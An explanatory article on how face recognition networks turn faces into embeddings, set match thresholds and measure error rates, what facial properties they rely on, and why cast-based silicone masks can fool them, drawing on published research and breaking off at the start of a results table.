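# Face recognition as pattern matching: casts, masks and liveness detection

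## What does a face recognition system compute?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images. Phones use it to unlock, banks to check customers who open an account from home, border gates to compare a traveller with a passport photo, and police forces to search large photo collections for an unknown face. Current systems use a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of numerical weights set by training on example photographs. The network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system then compares that embedding with one it stored earlier for a known person.

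A face recognition system compares appearance. A mask, a printed photograph or a cast of someone's face can produce a camera image much like one of the real face. Many systems therefore add liveness detection, a separate set of automatic checks that a living face is in front of the camera.

### From photograph to embedding

A face detector first finds the face in the picture and draws a box round it. A second program then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes. The next step is alignment. Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel describe a typical version in *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks*. They find seven landmarks and work out the two eye centres, then rotate and scale the picture until the line between the eye centres is level and has a set length. This removes differences in head tilt and camera distance, which have nothing to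 do with whose face it is. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, cite an increase from 98.87% to 99.63% in the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, when alignment was used, which means about two thirds fewer errors.

The aligned crop goes into a convolutional network. A convolution lays a small grid of weights, say three by three, over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. It then shifts the grid and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The result is a new image with high values wherever a patch resembled the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. Each layer of the network applies many such grids, and the next layer applies its own grids to the results, so later layers respond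 to larger and more complicated arrangements of texture and shape. Training sets the weights, so nobody picks the patterns by hand.

The last layer condenses all this into the embedding, which has a fixed length. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose training method became a standard one, uses crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers. The version of FaceNet that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested produces embeddings of 128 numbers. The individual numbers generally have no plain meaning, such as the width of a nose, and are useful only together.

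When a person enrols, the system stores one or more embeddings of their face as a template. Some authors call every embedding a template, even if it isn't stored. When there are several enrolment photos, Deng and colleagues average the embeddings into one, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep them all and average the resulting scores.

### The match score and the threshold

Before comparing two embeddings, the system usually scales each to length 1, so that only its direction counts. The match score is then the cosine of the angle between them, which the system computes by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The score is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

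Vectors of three numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the template is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a new photo of the same person gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a photo of a stranger gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1.

- Same person: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.
- Stranger: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the first photo and rejects the second. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the system accepts any picture whose embedding lies within 60 degrees of the template, regardless of what was in front of the camera.

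Real scores overlap, and so every threshold makes mistakes of two kinds. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts when nobody is trying to deceive it. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects. Suppose five comparisons of people with their own templates score 0.96, 0.88, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.46, and five comparisons between different people score 0.55, 0.36, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05. Moving the threshold then has this effect:

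| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 40% |

A better network pushes the two groups of scores further apart, which lowers both error rates. With a given network, moving the threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and *Face Recognition*, a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Grother, 2026), describes it as the owner's way of implementing a policy. A bank that fears fraud will set a high threshold and accept that it will annoy some customers by wrongly rejecting them.

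A raw score means little without its false match rate (FMR). Grother ran two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four commercial algorithms. A 2025 product scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, with an FMR below one in two million. A 2014 product gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them because different people reach that score on its scale about once in 500 comparisons.

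The FMR also varies between groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tabulates how both error rates vary by age, sex and race. In one of Grother's examples, an algorithm ran at a single fixed threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for one region of birth to about 1 in 1,550 for another. Apple puts the chance of a false match at about one in a million for Face ID, the face unlock on its phones, and warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

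### Verification and search

All of this describes one-to-one verification. Somebody claims an identity, by holding up a passport or picking up a locked phone, and the system compares their face with that one person's template. In a one-to-many search, nobody claims an identity, so the system compares the new embedding with every template in a gallery and returns the closest ones. An investigator may ask for the best eight candidates, whatever their scores, and review them by eye, but a system that runs without human review needs a score threshold.

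Search needs a lower false match rate (FMR) than one-to-one comparison because it makes so many comparisons. At an FMR of one in a million, a search through 12 million strangers would return about twelve false matches on average. Search therefore has its own error rates. NIST measures the false negative identification rate by searching for people who are in the gallery and counting the share of searches in which the right person does not appear at or above the threshold. Good algorithms are surprisingly accurate with galleries of this size. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with later photos of himself. In the 2026 round, the algorithms ranked him first even from a photo with his head turned 90 degrees.

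The attacks that matter for casts and masks are mostly attacks on verification, where the attacker knows in advance whose template to match.

### How training shapes the embedding

Training starts from a large collection of photographs sorted by label, a tag shared by a set of photographs. MS1MV2, one of the collections that Deng and colleagues used, holds 5.8 million photographs under about 85,000 labels, an average of about 68 per label.

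During training the network has an extra final layer, which holds one list of weights for each label and uses them to sort photographs into their sets. The loss is a number that measures how badly the sorting goes, and training adjusts all the weights, step by step, to bring it down. With the ordinary loss for such tasks, called softmax, the network learns to sort the people in the collection. Deng and colleagues argue that this leaves the embeddings too loosely grouped for the real task, which is to compare people who were never in the collection. Their remedy is a margin:

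$$A_i = \exp\big(s\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)\big), \qquad B_i = \sum_{1\le j\le n,\; j\neq y_i} \exp(s\cos\theta_j)$$

$$P_i = \frac{A_i}{A_i+B_i}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\,(\log P_1 + \log P_2 + \dots + \log P_N)$$

The symbols are:

- $N$ is the number of photographs in the batch that training handles at one step, and $i$ numbers them.
- $n$ is the number of labels in the collection, and $j$ numbers those.
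- $y_i$ is the label of photograph $i$.
- $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding of photograph $i$ and the weight list of label $j$, both scaled to length 1. The weight list works as a kind of centre for all the photographs with that label.
- $\theta_{y_i}$ is the angle to the centre of the photograph's own label.
- $m$ is the margin, an extra angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.
- $s$ is a scale factor of 64, which makes small differences between cosines count.

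$A_i$ measures how strongly photograph $i$ matches its own label, and $B_i$ how strongly it matches all the other labels together. The fraction $P_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right label, and the loss $L$ is small when that probability is close to 1. The margin makes the task harder by adding 29 degrees, in the formula, to the angle between each photograph and its own centre.

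If a photograph is 30 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the only competing one, the exponents without the margin are 64 × 0.866 = 55.4 and 64 × 0.5 = 32.0. The right label gets a probability of nearly 1, the loss is practically zero, and training has nothing left to improve. With the margin, the first exponent drops to 64 × cos(58.6°) = 33.3. The right label now gets a probability of about 0.79 and the loss is about 0.24, so training continues to pull the photograph towards its own centre and away from the other. In the training runs of Deng and colleagues, the angle between a photograph and its own centre started at around 90 degrees and ended at around 30. Varying the margin from 0.4 to 0.55 changed accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point on each of three test sets.

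After training, Deng and colleagues discarded the final layer and kept only the part of the network that produces embeddings. They also removed everyone in the test photographs from the training data, so they tested the network on faces that were new to it. Because the network can produce embeddings for new faces, a phone can enrol its owner without retraining.

The labels come from people and files, and some are wrong. Deng and colleagues hired annotators of matching ethnicity to clean up their collection, because borderline pictures are hard to sort for someone who does not know the person. Grother lists label errors, where one person appears in a database under two identities, as one cause of suspiciously high scores between supposedly different people.

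Even a perfect label shows only which photographs belong together. The training data doesn't record whether the subject was alive, or whether its surface was skin, silicone or paper. If a photograph of a waxwork had been included in a film star's set by mistake, the loss would have pulled its embedding towards the star's centre along with the others. The embedding may retain some information about the material by accident, but a network can reach a very low loss without it.

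### How accurate recognisers are now

In its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE, formerly FRVT), NIST tests algorithms from developers around the world on government photographs and updates the results several times a year. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the one-to-one table as of 19 October 2026, with 451 algorithms, one per developer. Neurotechnology sells one of these algorithms, so it has a commercial interest in how the results are presented, though other developers have the best figures in every row.

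| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photo, head angles 45° or more apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

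In the third row, the best algorithm wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of different people and rejects about one genuine traveller in 700. The leading algorithms have little room to improve on photographs of this quality, since the best result for two border photos was already 0.32% in March 2023. Kiosk pictures are much harder to match because nobody supervises the capture and many faces tilt downwards or fall partly outside the frame. Products also differ more than the top results suggest. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in an earlier 2026 edition, the algorithm in 112th place on border photos had an FNMR of 1.08%, several times that of the leaders.

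### Error rates under attack

The false matches in NIST's table come from ordinary photographs of different people who were not trying to pass for each other. The FMR does not measure how often a deliberate impostor would succeed, and Grother lists attacks among the caveats to his very favourable account of accuracy.

A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a biometric system by showing its camera a photo, a screen, a mask or other copy, or a disguise. Grother describes an attacker who wants to pass for someone else as trying to maximise the similarity score. An injection attack instead replaces the camera's images with false ones fed directly into the software, and the recogniser may be just as vulnerable to it. The impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR) is the share of presentation attacks that the recogniser accepts as the person imitated. It depends on the same threshold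 as the FMR but can be far higher. In silicone mask tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it was higher by a factor of ten or more.

Liveness detection has its own threshold, and moving it lowers one of two error rates while raising the other. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom it rejects as attacks. Both terms come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD). PAD is the standard's broader term for what liveness detection does. The 2023 edition keeps both error rates but replaces "impostor attack presentation match rate" (IAPMR) with "impostor attack presentation accept rate" (IAPAR), though much of the research literature still uses the older name.

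To get into a system that has both parts, a copy must match the template and pass the liveness check. If these two outcomes are independent, an IAPMR of 50% and an APCER of 4% mean that 2% of attacks succeed. They may well not be independent, because a more careful copy could do better on both, and the true figure would then be higher than 2%.

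## Which properties of a face does the network respond to?

Training moves the embeddings of photographs with the same label closer together, but the loss does not specify which properties of a face the network should use to do this. Researchers have to find out afterwards, usually by changing one property and measuring how far the embedding moves.

Face recognition is often described as matching "features" or "a configuration of features". "Features" can mean single parts of the face, such as the eyes, brows and lips, or their arrangement, such as the distance from the nose to the mouth. It can also mean the colour and markings of the surface, which researchers call texture. Engineers also use the word for the numbers in the embedding.

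Many experiments use computer-generated faces, because a program can change one property and hold the rest fixed. These programs divide a face into shape (the position of every point on the surface) and texture (the colour of every point). Shape covers both the form of each part and the arrangement of the parts. Texture covers skin tone and wrinkles, but also the colour of the eyebrows, lips and irises. A network that responds strongly to texture may therefore be responding largely to the eyes and eyebrows, which most people would call parts rather than texture.

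### Single parts

One way to find out which parts of a face matter to the network is to cover them. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, describe a method that needs only match scores, so it works on any recogniser. The method places small black squares at random on one photograph and computes its match score with a second, uncovered photograph. It repeats this many times with different squares, then calculates for each pixel how strongly the score correlates with that pixel being visible. Pixels with a positive correlation contribute to the match, and those with a negative correlation count against it. The method plots these correlations over the face as a heat map.

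In *Shape vs. Texture*, Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) covered parts of the face to make heat maps of the regions that four state-of-the-art recognisers relied on. The region around the eyes mattered most when texture drove the match, while the contributions were spread more evenly across the face when shape drove it.

*Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy, 2020) describes an older and much smaller experiment that compared a network with people. The researchers trained the network to distinguish 17 actors, using 100 photographs of each, and traced its output back to the pixels that raised it most. They also asked online workers to draw a box round the most distinctive part of each face. The 5,354 boxes clustered around the eyes for every actor. The network's output also depended on the eyes, but for some of the men it depended on forehead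 wrinkles, and for others on laugh lines. These details may not carry over to a recogniser trained on tens of thousands of people, because a few wrinkles can be enough to separate 17 people but not thousands who all have wrinkles.

Changing parts of a face gives better evidence of which parts matter. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) cites work by Abudarham, Shkiller and Yovel on "critical features", a small set of facial properties that includes properties of the eyes, brows and lips. When the researchers replaced these features in a photograph, people took the face for someone else's. People remained sensitive to the same features when the head turned, which makes them useful for recognition from different angles. Networks trained on faces were also sensitive to these features, but networks trained on everyday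 objects were not. This suggests that the sensitivity comes from training on faces rather than from a general property of image networks. However, the list of features started from human judgements, so it could miss properties that matter to a network but that people overlook.

### Arrangement

Strehle and colleagues tested arrangement directly. They took frontal photographs of 48 women and made four pairs of edited pictures from each. In one pair they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, and in another they moved the mouth up or down. For comparison, they made a third pair by replacing the eyes with those of two other women, one for each picture, and a fourth by replacing the mouth in the same way. They ran the 192 pairs (384 pictures) through two networks of very different design, both with embeddings of 512 numbers, and measured the distance within each pair as 1 minus the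 cosine.

Both networks responded to all the edits, but more to changed distances than to swapped parts. Moving the mouth had the largest effect. The two networks gave similar results for which pairs differed most, with a correlation of 0.92.

Strehle and colleagues also measured the distance between the raw pixel values, to check whether moving a mouth simply changes more of the picture than replacing it does. Changes of arrangement did alter the pictures somewhat more than swapped parts did. But the distances for arrangement were larger in the embeddings than in the pixels, while the distances for swapped parts were about the same in both. The researchers concluded that the networks amplify differences of arrangement.

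There is good evidence that the embedding registers how the parts of a face are arranged, but weaker evidence that arrangement counts for more than the parts themselves. An experimenter judged when a moved feature looked just noticeably different, and replacing an eye has no comparable stopping point. The check also treats distances between pixel lists and distances between embeddings as if they were on the same scale. The experiment measured distances without applying a threshold, so it doesn't show how many of the edited faces would still have matched the original.

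Alignment makes it less accurate to say that a recogniser measures distances on the face. If alignment fixes the distance between the eyes, a face with wide-set eyes has a nose, mouth and outline that are smaller than usual in the crop. The crop preserves only relative distances, which the network receives as positions in an image.

Psychologists test the role of arrangement more indirectly, by turning faces upside down. This makes faces much harder for people to recognise, and the loss is greater than for most other objects. A common explanation is that inversion disrupts the perception of a face's arrangement. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found that many such human effects appear in networks trained to recognise faces, without being built in. But a network that they trained to recognise cars did worse on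 upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. They therefore suggest that the computations behind face recognition may not be so special. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied how many upright faces of one group a network was trained on. Training on more of these faces increased the network's disadvantage with upside-down faces and with faces of other groups.

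The inversion effect in networks is thus evidence about their training pictures, not proof that they assemble a face from its parts as people supposedly do. It has little effect in a complete recognition system, because alignment turns the face upright before the network processes it, if the landmark program finds the eyes.

### Shape and texture in a network trained on rendered faces

A striking result on texture comes from a network that had never processed a photograph. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) built a face generator from 3D scans of 872 real people. They statistically estimated how much of each face was explained by age, sex and ethnicity, and described the rest with separate lists of coefficients for shape and texture. Random coefficients then defined a new person.

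They made 2,000 such people and rendered each at three ages, with seven expressions, 25 head orientations and 25 directions of light, for 13,125 pictures per person and a little over 26 million in all. A 10-layer network was trained on 60% of the pictures to identify the person, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the rest.

For two of the 2,000 people, Xu and colleagues then added random noise to the coefficients, at 0.8 times the coefficients' strength. The network still named the right person every time when only the shape was changed, but its accuracy fell by about 55% when only the texture was changed. Human observers tend to judge the opposite way. The faces with altered shape looked like slightly different people, while those with altered texture still looked like the same person.

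The researchers then raised the shape noise to five times the level that defined an identity and generated 1,000 faces for each of the two people. Many had features no living person could have. The network still assigned 97% of the faces to the original person for one identity and 94% for the other.

The design of the training set may explain much of this. Every generated person had a unique shape and a unique texture, so the network could have sorted the pictures by either one alone. Texture was probably easier to learn. Xu and colleagues found that, in the layer just below the output, the response to shape still varied with the orientation of the head, while the response to texture hardly did.

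For one of the two people, the network's output varied with the shape of the jaw, mouth and forehead, and with the colour around the mouth. For the other, it varied with the shape of the cheeks and the colour of the forehead. But the variation was rarely large enough to change which of the 2,000 names ranked first.

This was one small network, trained on rendered faces and tested with two identities. It had to choose one of 2,000 names, so it matched a grotesque face to the original person as long as no other name scored higher. A recogniser at a border gate instead applies a verification threshold, which might have ruled out many of the same faces, so the figures of 97% and 94% are not false match rates.

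### Shape and texture in networks trained on photographs

A person's colouring varies between photographs with make-up, sunburn, the camera and the lighting. A network trained on photographs would therefore benefit more from using shape than the one Xu and colleagues tested, but the evidence is mixed on how much it does so.

Plesko and colleagues swapped shape and texture between synthetic faces. They then compared how current recognisers responded to a face with the right texture and the wrong shape, and to one with the right shape and the wrong texture. Texture tended to count for more, but this tendency is much milder than the near-indifference to shape found in the rendered-face network.

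Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, found the opposite with an Inception-ResNet, a type of network used in a common version of FaceNet. They generated sets of three faces, a target and two alternatives that differed from it in shape or texture to varying degrees, and tested which alternative people and the network treated as more similar to the target. In front view, people's choices favoured shape on 70.1% of trials and the network's embeddings on 60.4%. When the alternatives were turned 22.5 degrees to the side, the figures were 60.07% and 58.3%. People and the network also tended to favour shape on the same items, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.46.

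The studies may disagree partly because they tested different networks. A deeper problem is that shape and texture have no common unit, so it is hard to say how large a difference in shape would fairly match a given difference in texture. If an experimenter makes the shape differences large and the texture differences small, more of the comparisons will depend on shape.

Research on object recognition has met the same difficulty. In a well-known experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Networks tended to identify the object by its surface, while people tended to go by the outline. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that the result depends on the training data and on how well the experimenter balances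 the two cues. It also stresses that such a test shows which cue the network follows when the two conflict. The network may still represent the other cue and use it in ordinary pictures, where the two agree. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks favour texture by design and that more data will not change this, but he too describes the literature as split.

Removing texture avoids the problem of balance. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, tested networks on faces with geometry but no surface colouring. Networks they had trained further on face photographs almost completely failed to generalise to these faces, but networks trained only on the colourless faces generalised readily to ordinary textured ones. So a network can learn to recognise people by geometry, but training on photographs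 doesn't make it do so. The photograph-trained networks may have failed partly because networks often do badly on kinds of image absent from their training.

Lee and colleagues also found that networks trained on coloured faces became less dependent on texture when they had to recognise emotions as well as people. Expressions change the shape of a face but leave its colouring much the same, so a network must use shape to tell a smile from a frown.

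These results conflict less than they appear to. The network receives a flat picture with no direct measurement of depth, so the shape of a nose affects this input only through its outline, its shading and the positions of the markings around it. When the surface looks normal, a change in shape alters all of these and moves the embedding, as Strehle and Tong found. Removing the colouring takes away much of the information the network learned to use, and an unpainted plaster cast comes close to this.

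Some indirect evidence also favours shape. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, cite work by Ren and colleagues, who reconstructed faces from embeddings and checked which attributes were preserved. Jawline and facial proportions were preserved better than expression and head pose. This compares shape with temporary changes, but not with skin or eye colour.

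### Caricatures

Networks respond quite differently to caricature and random noise. A caricature exaggerates the features that already distinguish a face, while random noise alters the face in no particular direction.

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They tested it with laser scans of 70 men and 70 women, each expressed as a set of differences from the average face in both shape and colour. Multiplying those differences by a number changes how distinctive the face is:

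$$F_k = \bar{F} + k\,(F - \bar{F})$$

Here $F$ is the person's face, $\bar{F}$ is the average face and $k$ is the strength of the identity. A nose that is 4 mm longer than average becomes 5 mm longer than average in the caricature with $k = 1.25$, and 1 mm longer in the weakened version with $k = 0.25$. Hill and colleagues rendered every face at five strengths (0.25 to 1.25), from five angles and under two kinds of lighting, for a total of 7,000 pictures.

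The network told people apart more accurately from caricatures than from true faces. Similarity scores between pictures of the same person stayed about the same on average, but scores between different people fell, because exaggeration moved everyone further from everyone else. The embedding of a caricature was close to that of the true face. A version at three quarters of full strength was nearly as close, while versions at half or a quarter strength were clearly further away.

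The measurements of a face can therefore be wrong by a quarter of the face's difference from the average with little effect on the match, at least when all the errors are in the same direction. The recogniser is trained to tell people apart, so the match depends on how a face differs from other faces, not on whether its dimensions fall within a tolerance in millimetres.

Hill and colleagues' main network was a research network from 2018. They ran the same tests on a smaller network, with 15 convolution and pooling layers and different training data, to check that the results did not depend on one design. The main network's training method compares embeddings by angle, as ArcFace's does, so the finding may well hold for newer recognisers, but these tests do not establish that.

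### Head angle, lighting and other information in the embedding

Embeddings carry a good deal of information about the picture as well as the person, although an ideal embedding would be the same for every picture of a person. Hill and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only a weighted sum of the embedding's 512 numbers. These estimated the angle of the head with an average error of 6.34 degrees, and they could tell ambient light from a spotlight 95.21% of the time and men from women 98.21% of the time.

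The network's embeddings fall roughly into a male and a female region, with each person's pictures in a cluster inside one of them. Within a cluster, the pictures separate by lighting, and under each kind of lighting they line up by head angle. Hill and colleagues found that identity contributes far more to the distance between two pictures than lighting or angle does, except for faces close to the average. When $k$ was 0.5 or less, pictures of different people grouped together because they shared a head angle and lighting.

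Leroy and colleagues looked for similar structure in more recent networks. They tested FaceNet, two versions of ArcFace, and two later recognisers, AdaFace and SphereFaceR. In the 50-layer ArcFace, the average distance between two pictures of the same person from a standard set of photographs was 0.290, an angle of about 45 degrees. The average between different people was 0.996, almost exactly a right angle.

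They then used photographs of 1,965 celebrities, labelled yes or no for 40 attributes such as "male", "bald", "smiling" and "eyeglasses". For each attribute, they tested whether people who share it have closer embeddings than people who do not. For the large majority of attributes, the two sets of distances differed by more than chance would explain. Lasting attributes, such as being male or bald, had the strongest effects, while smiling and having the mouth slightly open had weaker ones. In all five networks, attributes that varied more among one person's photographs tended to affect the embeddings less, with correlations from −0.57 to −0.66. Even the strongest attribute did not separate people into distinct clusters the way identity does.

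Within the pictures of one person, Leroy and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, and followed the embedding as it moved. Their measure, which they call invariance energy, is

$$\mathcal{E} = \text{the average of } 1 - v(e)\cdot v(e')$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are two nearby embeddings of the same person, and $v(e)$ is the direction in which $e$ moves when the attribute changes slightly, scaled to length 1. Suppose the attribute is age. If ageing moves all of a person's embeddings in the same direction, the product is 1 and the energy is 0, so age has a consistent effect. If the directions are at right angles on average, the energy is 1, and the maximum is 2. The idea is that a network trained to disregard an attribute will have crumpled it up, so that the same small change moves neighbouring embeddings in unrelated directions.

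Leroy and colleagues computed this measure for FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, using more than 120,000 pictures of 40 synthetic people. All three networks were least sensitive to contrast and lighting, and most sensitive to head angle and age. FaceNet, the oldest, was more sensitive than the other two to every attribute. To check the measure, the researchers trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on pictures in which only one attribute varied, and the energy for that attribute rose the most.

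The measure doesn't include how far an embedding moves, so it cannot show how many matches a change of age or angle would spoil. For the same reason, the result on lighting does not necessarily contradict Hill and colleagues' result. They distinguished two very different lighting set-ups in one network, while Leroy and colleagues followed the direction of small changes in other networks.

The embeddings kept some information about head angle, lighting and baldness even though nobody had labelled the training pictures for these properties, so they could also keep some information about a surface's material. But a recognition system doesn't extract this information. A difference in material affects the match score only by changing the embedding, as a new haircut might.

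### Comparison with human judgements of similarity

If a network responds to the same properties as people do, it should rank pairs of faces by similarity in roughly the same order. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, tested this with 864 people, who each arranged pairs of faces on a screen, six pairs at a time, from "same person" to most dissimilar.

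The researchers compared the rankings with those of six networks that had the same architecture but different training. Two were trained to identify people, and two to compress and reconstruct pictures. For each task, one network learned from photographs and the other from rendered faces. The fifth network was trained to recover the settings behind a rendered face, including its shape, texture, pose and lighting, and the sixth to sort photographs of everyday objects. Half of the sets of face pairs were random, and the researchers designed the other half to make the networks disagree.

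On random frontal views of rendered faces, all six networks matched human judgements about equally well. On the pairs designed to make the networks disagree, the one trained to identify people from photographs matched human judgements better than its counterpart trained on rendered faces, even though the test faces were rendered. This is a further reason for caution about the results of Xu and colleagues, since training on rendered faces alone can give a network an unusual measure of similarity. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, compared five networks with human ratings of generated faces. The networks predicted the ratings better when the shape and texture features they used overlapped more with those people used.

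Guo and colleagues tested six networks. The one trained to identify people from photographs did best on realistic synthetic portraits, but it fell behind on rendered faces turned to different angles, where the networks that had learned to recover the settings or to reconstruct photographs did best. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the identification network's reliance on cues that change with the viewpoint, which fits the sensitivity to head angle in ArcFace and AdaFace.

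Across all conditions combined, the network trained on everyday objects matched human judgements as well as the one trained to identify people. Agreement with human judgements is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything specific to faces. All six networks also fell well short of the highest agreement possible given the variation among participants. Their architecture, VGG-16, is older than those of current recognisers, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than about any product in use.

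### How accurate is "a configuration of features"?

The phrase is accurate insofar as both the parts of a face and their positions affect the embedding. Replacing the eyes or moving the mouth changes it, whereas a network that only counted patches of skin colour would not respond to a mouth moved up or down. The direct evidence on moved parts comes from network designs from 2017 and 2018, but newer recognisers make far fewer errors on lookalike strangers, so they have probably kept this sensitivity.

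The phrase is misleading when it suggests that the software locates the parts of the face and stores the distances between them. The landmarks used in alignment only position the picture. The phrase also leaves out surface colour, which matters more than shape in some tests, including those on the four recognisers of 2026. It also suggests that geometry alone identifies a person. Networks trained on photographs nearly fail on colourless faces, which is strong evidence against that for such networks. The claim that shape hardly matters rests on a single small network from 2018.

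## Why does a physical copy of a face match?

A replica is any physical three-dimensional copy of a person's face, such as a mask, a printed head, a wax figure or a face cast. A face cast is a mould or positive taken from a real face, or a sculpted copy of one, and a mask maker can work from it.

No replica produces exactly the same image as the person. Whether it matches depends on how much the physical differences between the replica and the face change the image, and how far that change shifts the embedding.

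### From surface to pixels

The brightness of a point in a photograph depends mainly on the colour of the surface, its shape and the light. For a matt surface, a simple formula combines them:

$$I = \rho\,L\cos\alpha$$

Here $I$ is the brightness, $\rho$ is the share of the light the surface reflects, $L$ is the strength of the light, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction of the light and the direction the surface faces. A colour camera records red, green and blue separately, each with its own $\rho$.

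A replica copies $\rho$ with paint or pigment and $\alpha$ with its shape. The light comes from the room and is the same for both. Suppose a point on a real cheek reflects half the light and faces 30 degrees away from the lamp. With $L = 1$, its brightness is 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.433. On the mask, the paint is slightly too dark ($\rho = 0.48$) and the surface is tilted another two degrees away, so the brightness is 0.407, or 6% lower. If the lamp is instead ten degrees further to the side, the real cheek's brightness is 0.383, or about 12% lower. In this example, moving the lamp changes the pixel more than replacing the face with a mask.

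The formula leaves out shine and the light that enters the skin, scatters below the surface and comes out nearby. Skin and silicone differ in both respects, but a recogniser's small crop hides much of the fine detail. If a face 15 cm wide fills the 112-pixel width of an ArcFace crop, each pixel covers about 1.3 mm, which is far larger than a pore. An ordinary camera also doesn't record differences in heat. Silicone masks that fooled recognisers in colour video were clearly darker than living faces in thermal images.

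### From pixels to embedding

Some differences between the copy and the real face remain in the crop, such as a slightly wrong skin tone, an unusually smooth surface, a fixed expression or an edge around the eyes. How much they change the embedding depends on training. The model is trained to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person in different light, with and without make-up, at different ages and through different cameras.

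The remaining differences between a mask and the real face look much like this everyday variation. A wrong skin tone resembles a change of lighting, and smooth silicone resembles make-up or a slightly blurred photograph. Training has made the network fairly insensitive to such changes. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, this insensitivity lets a recogniser identify someone on another day or in another room, but also makes it vulnerable to copies.

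Training doesn't teach the network to tell skin from silicone, because no label separates them. To teach it the difference, a developer would need pictures of masks with their own labels. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) expected recognisers to be vulnerable for this reason.

A mask still moves the embedding to some extent. In the earlier example with three numbers, the template was (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose a mask of the same person gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). The match score is

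0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64,

which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. The new photo of the real person scored 0.96 and the stranger 0.36, so the mask falls in between, and it passes the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep the mask out, at the usual cost of a higher FNMR.

### Silicone masks made from casts

Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the first systematic test of custom silicone masks in 2018. A special-effects company took casts of six people's faces and used them to make flexible masks, with eyebrows and colouring finished by hand. Each mask cost about 4,000 dollars. Two people took turns wearing each mask in some videos, and in others the mask sat on a fitted stand with glass eyes. The researchers filmed the masks under four kinds of lighting and collected 160 attack videos, along with 88 videos of 14 real people, including the six whose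 faces the company had copied.

They enrolled each of those six people with one frontal photograph and three videos. They then ran more pictures of the six, the videos of the other eight people and the mask videos through three networks: FaceNet, the compact LightCNN, and VGG-Face, which has about ten times as many weights as LightCNN. They compared each mask only with the person it copied.

| Network | FMR | FNMR | IAPMR (95% confidence interval) | IAPMR, mask worn | IAPMR, mask on stand |
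|---|---|---|---|---|---|
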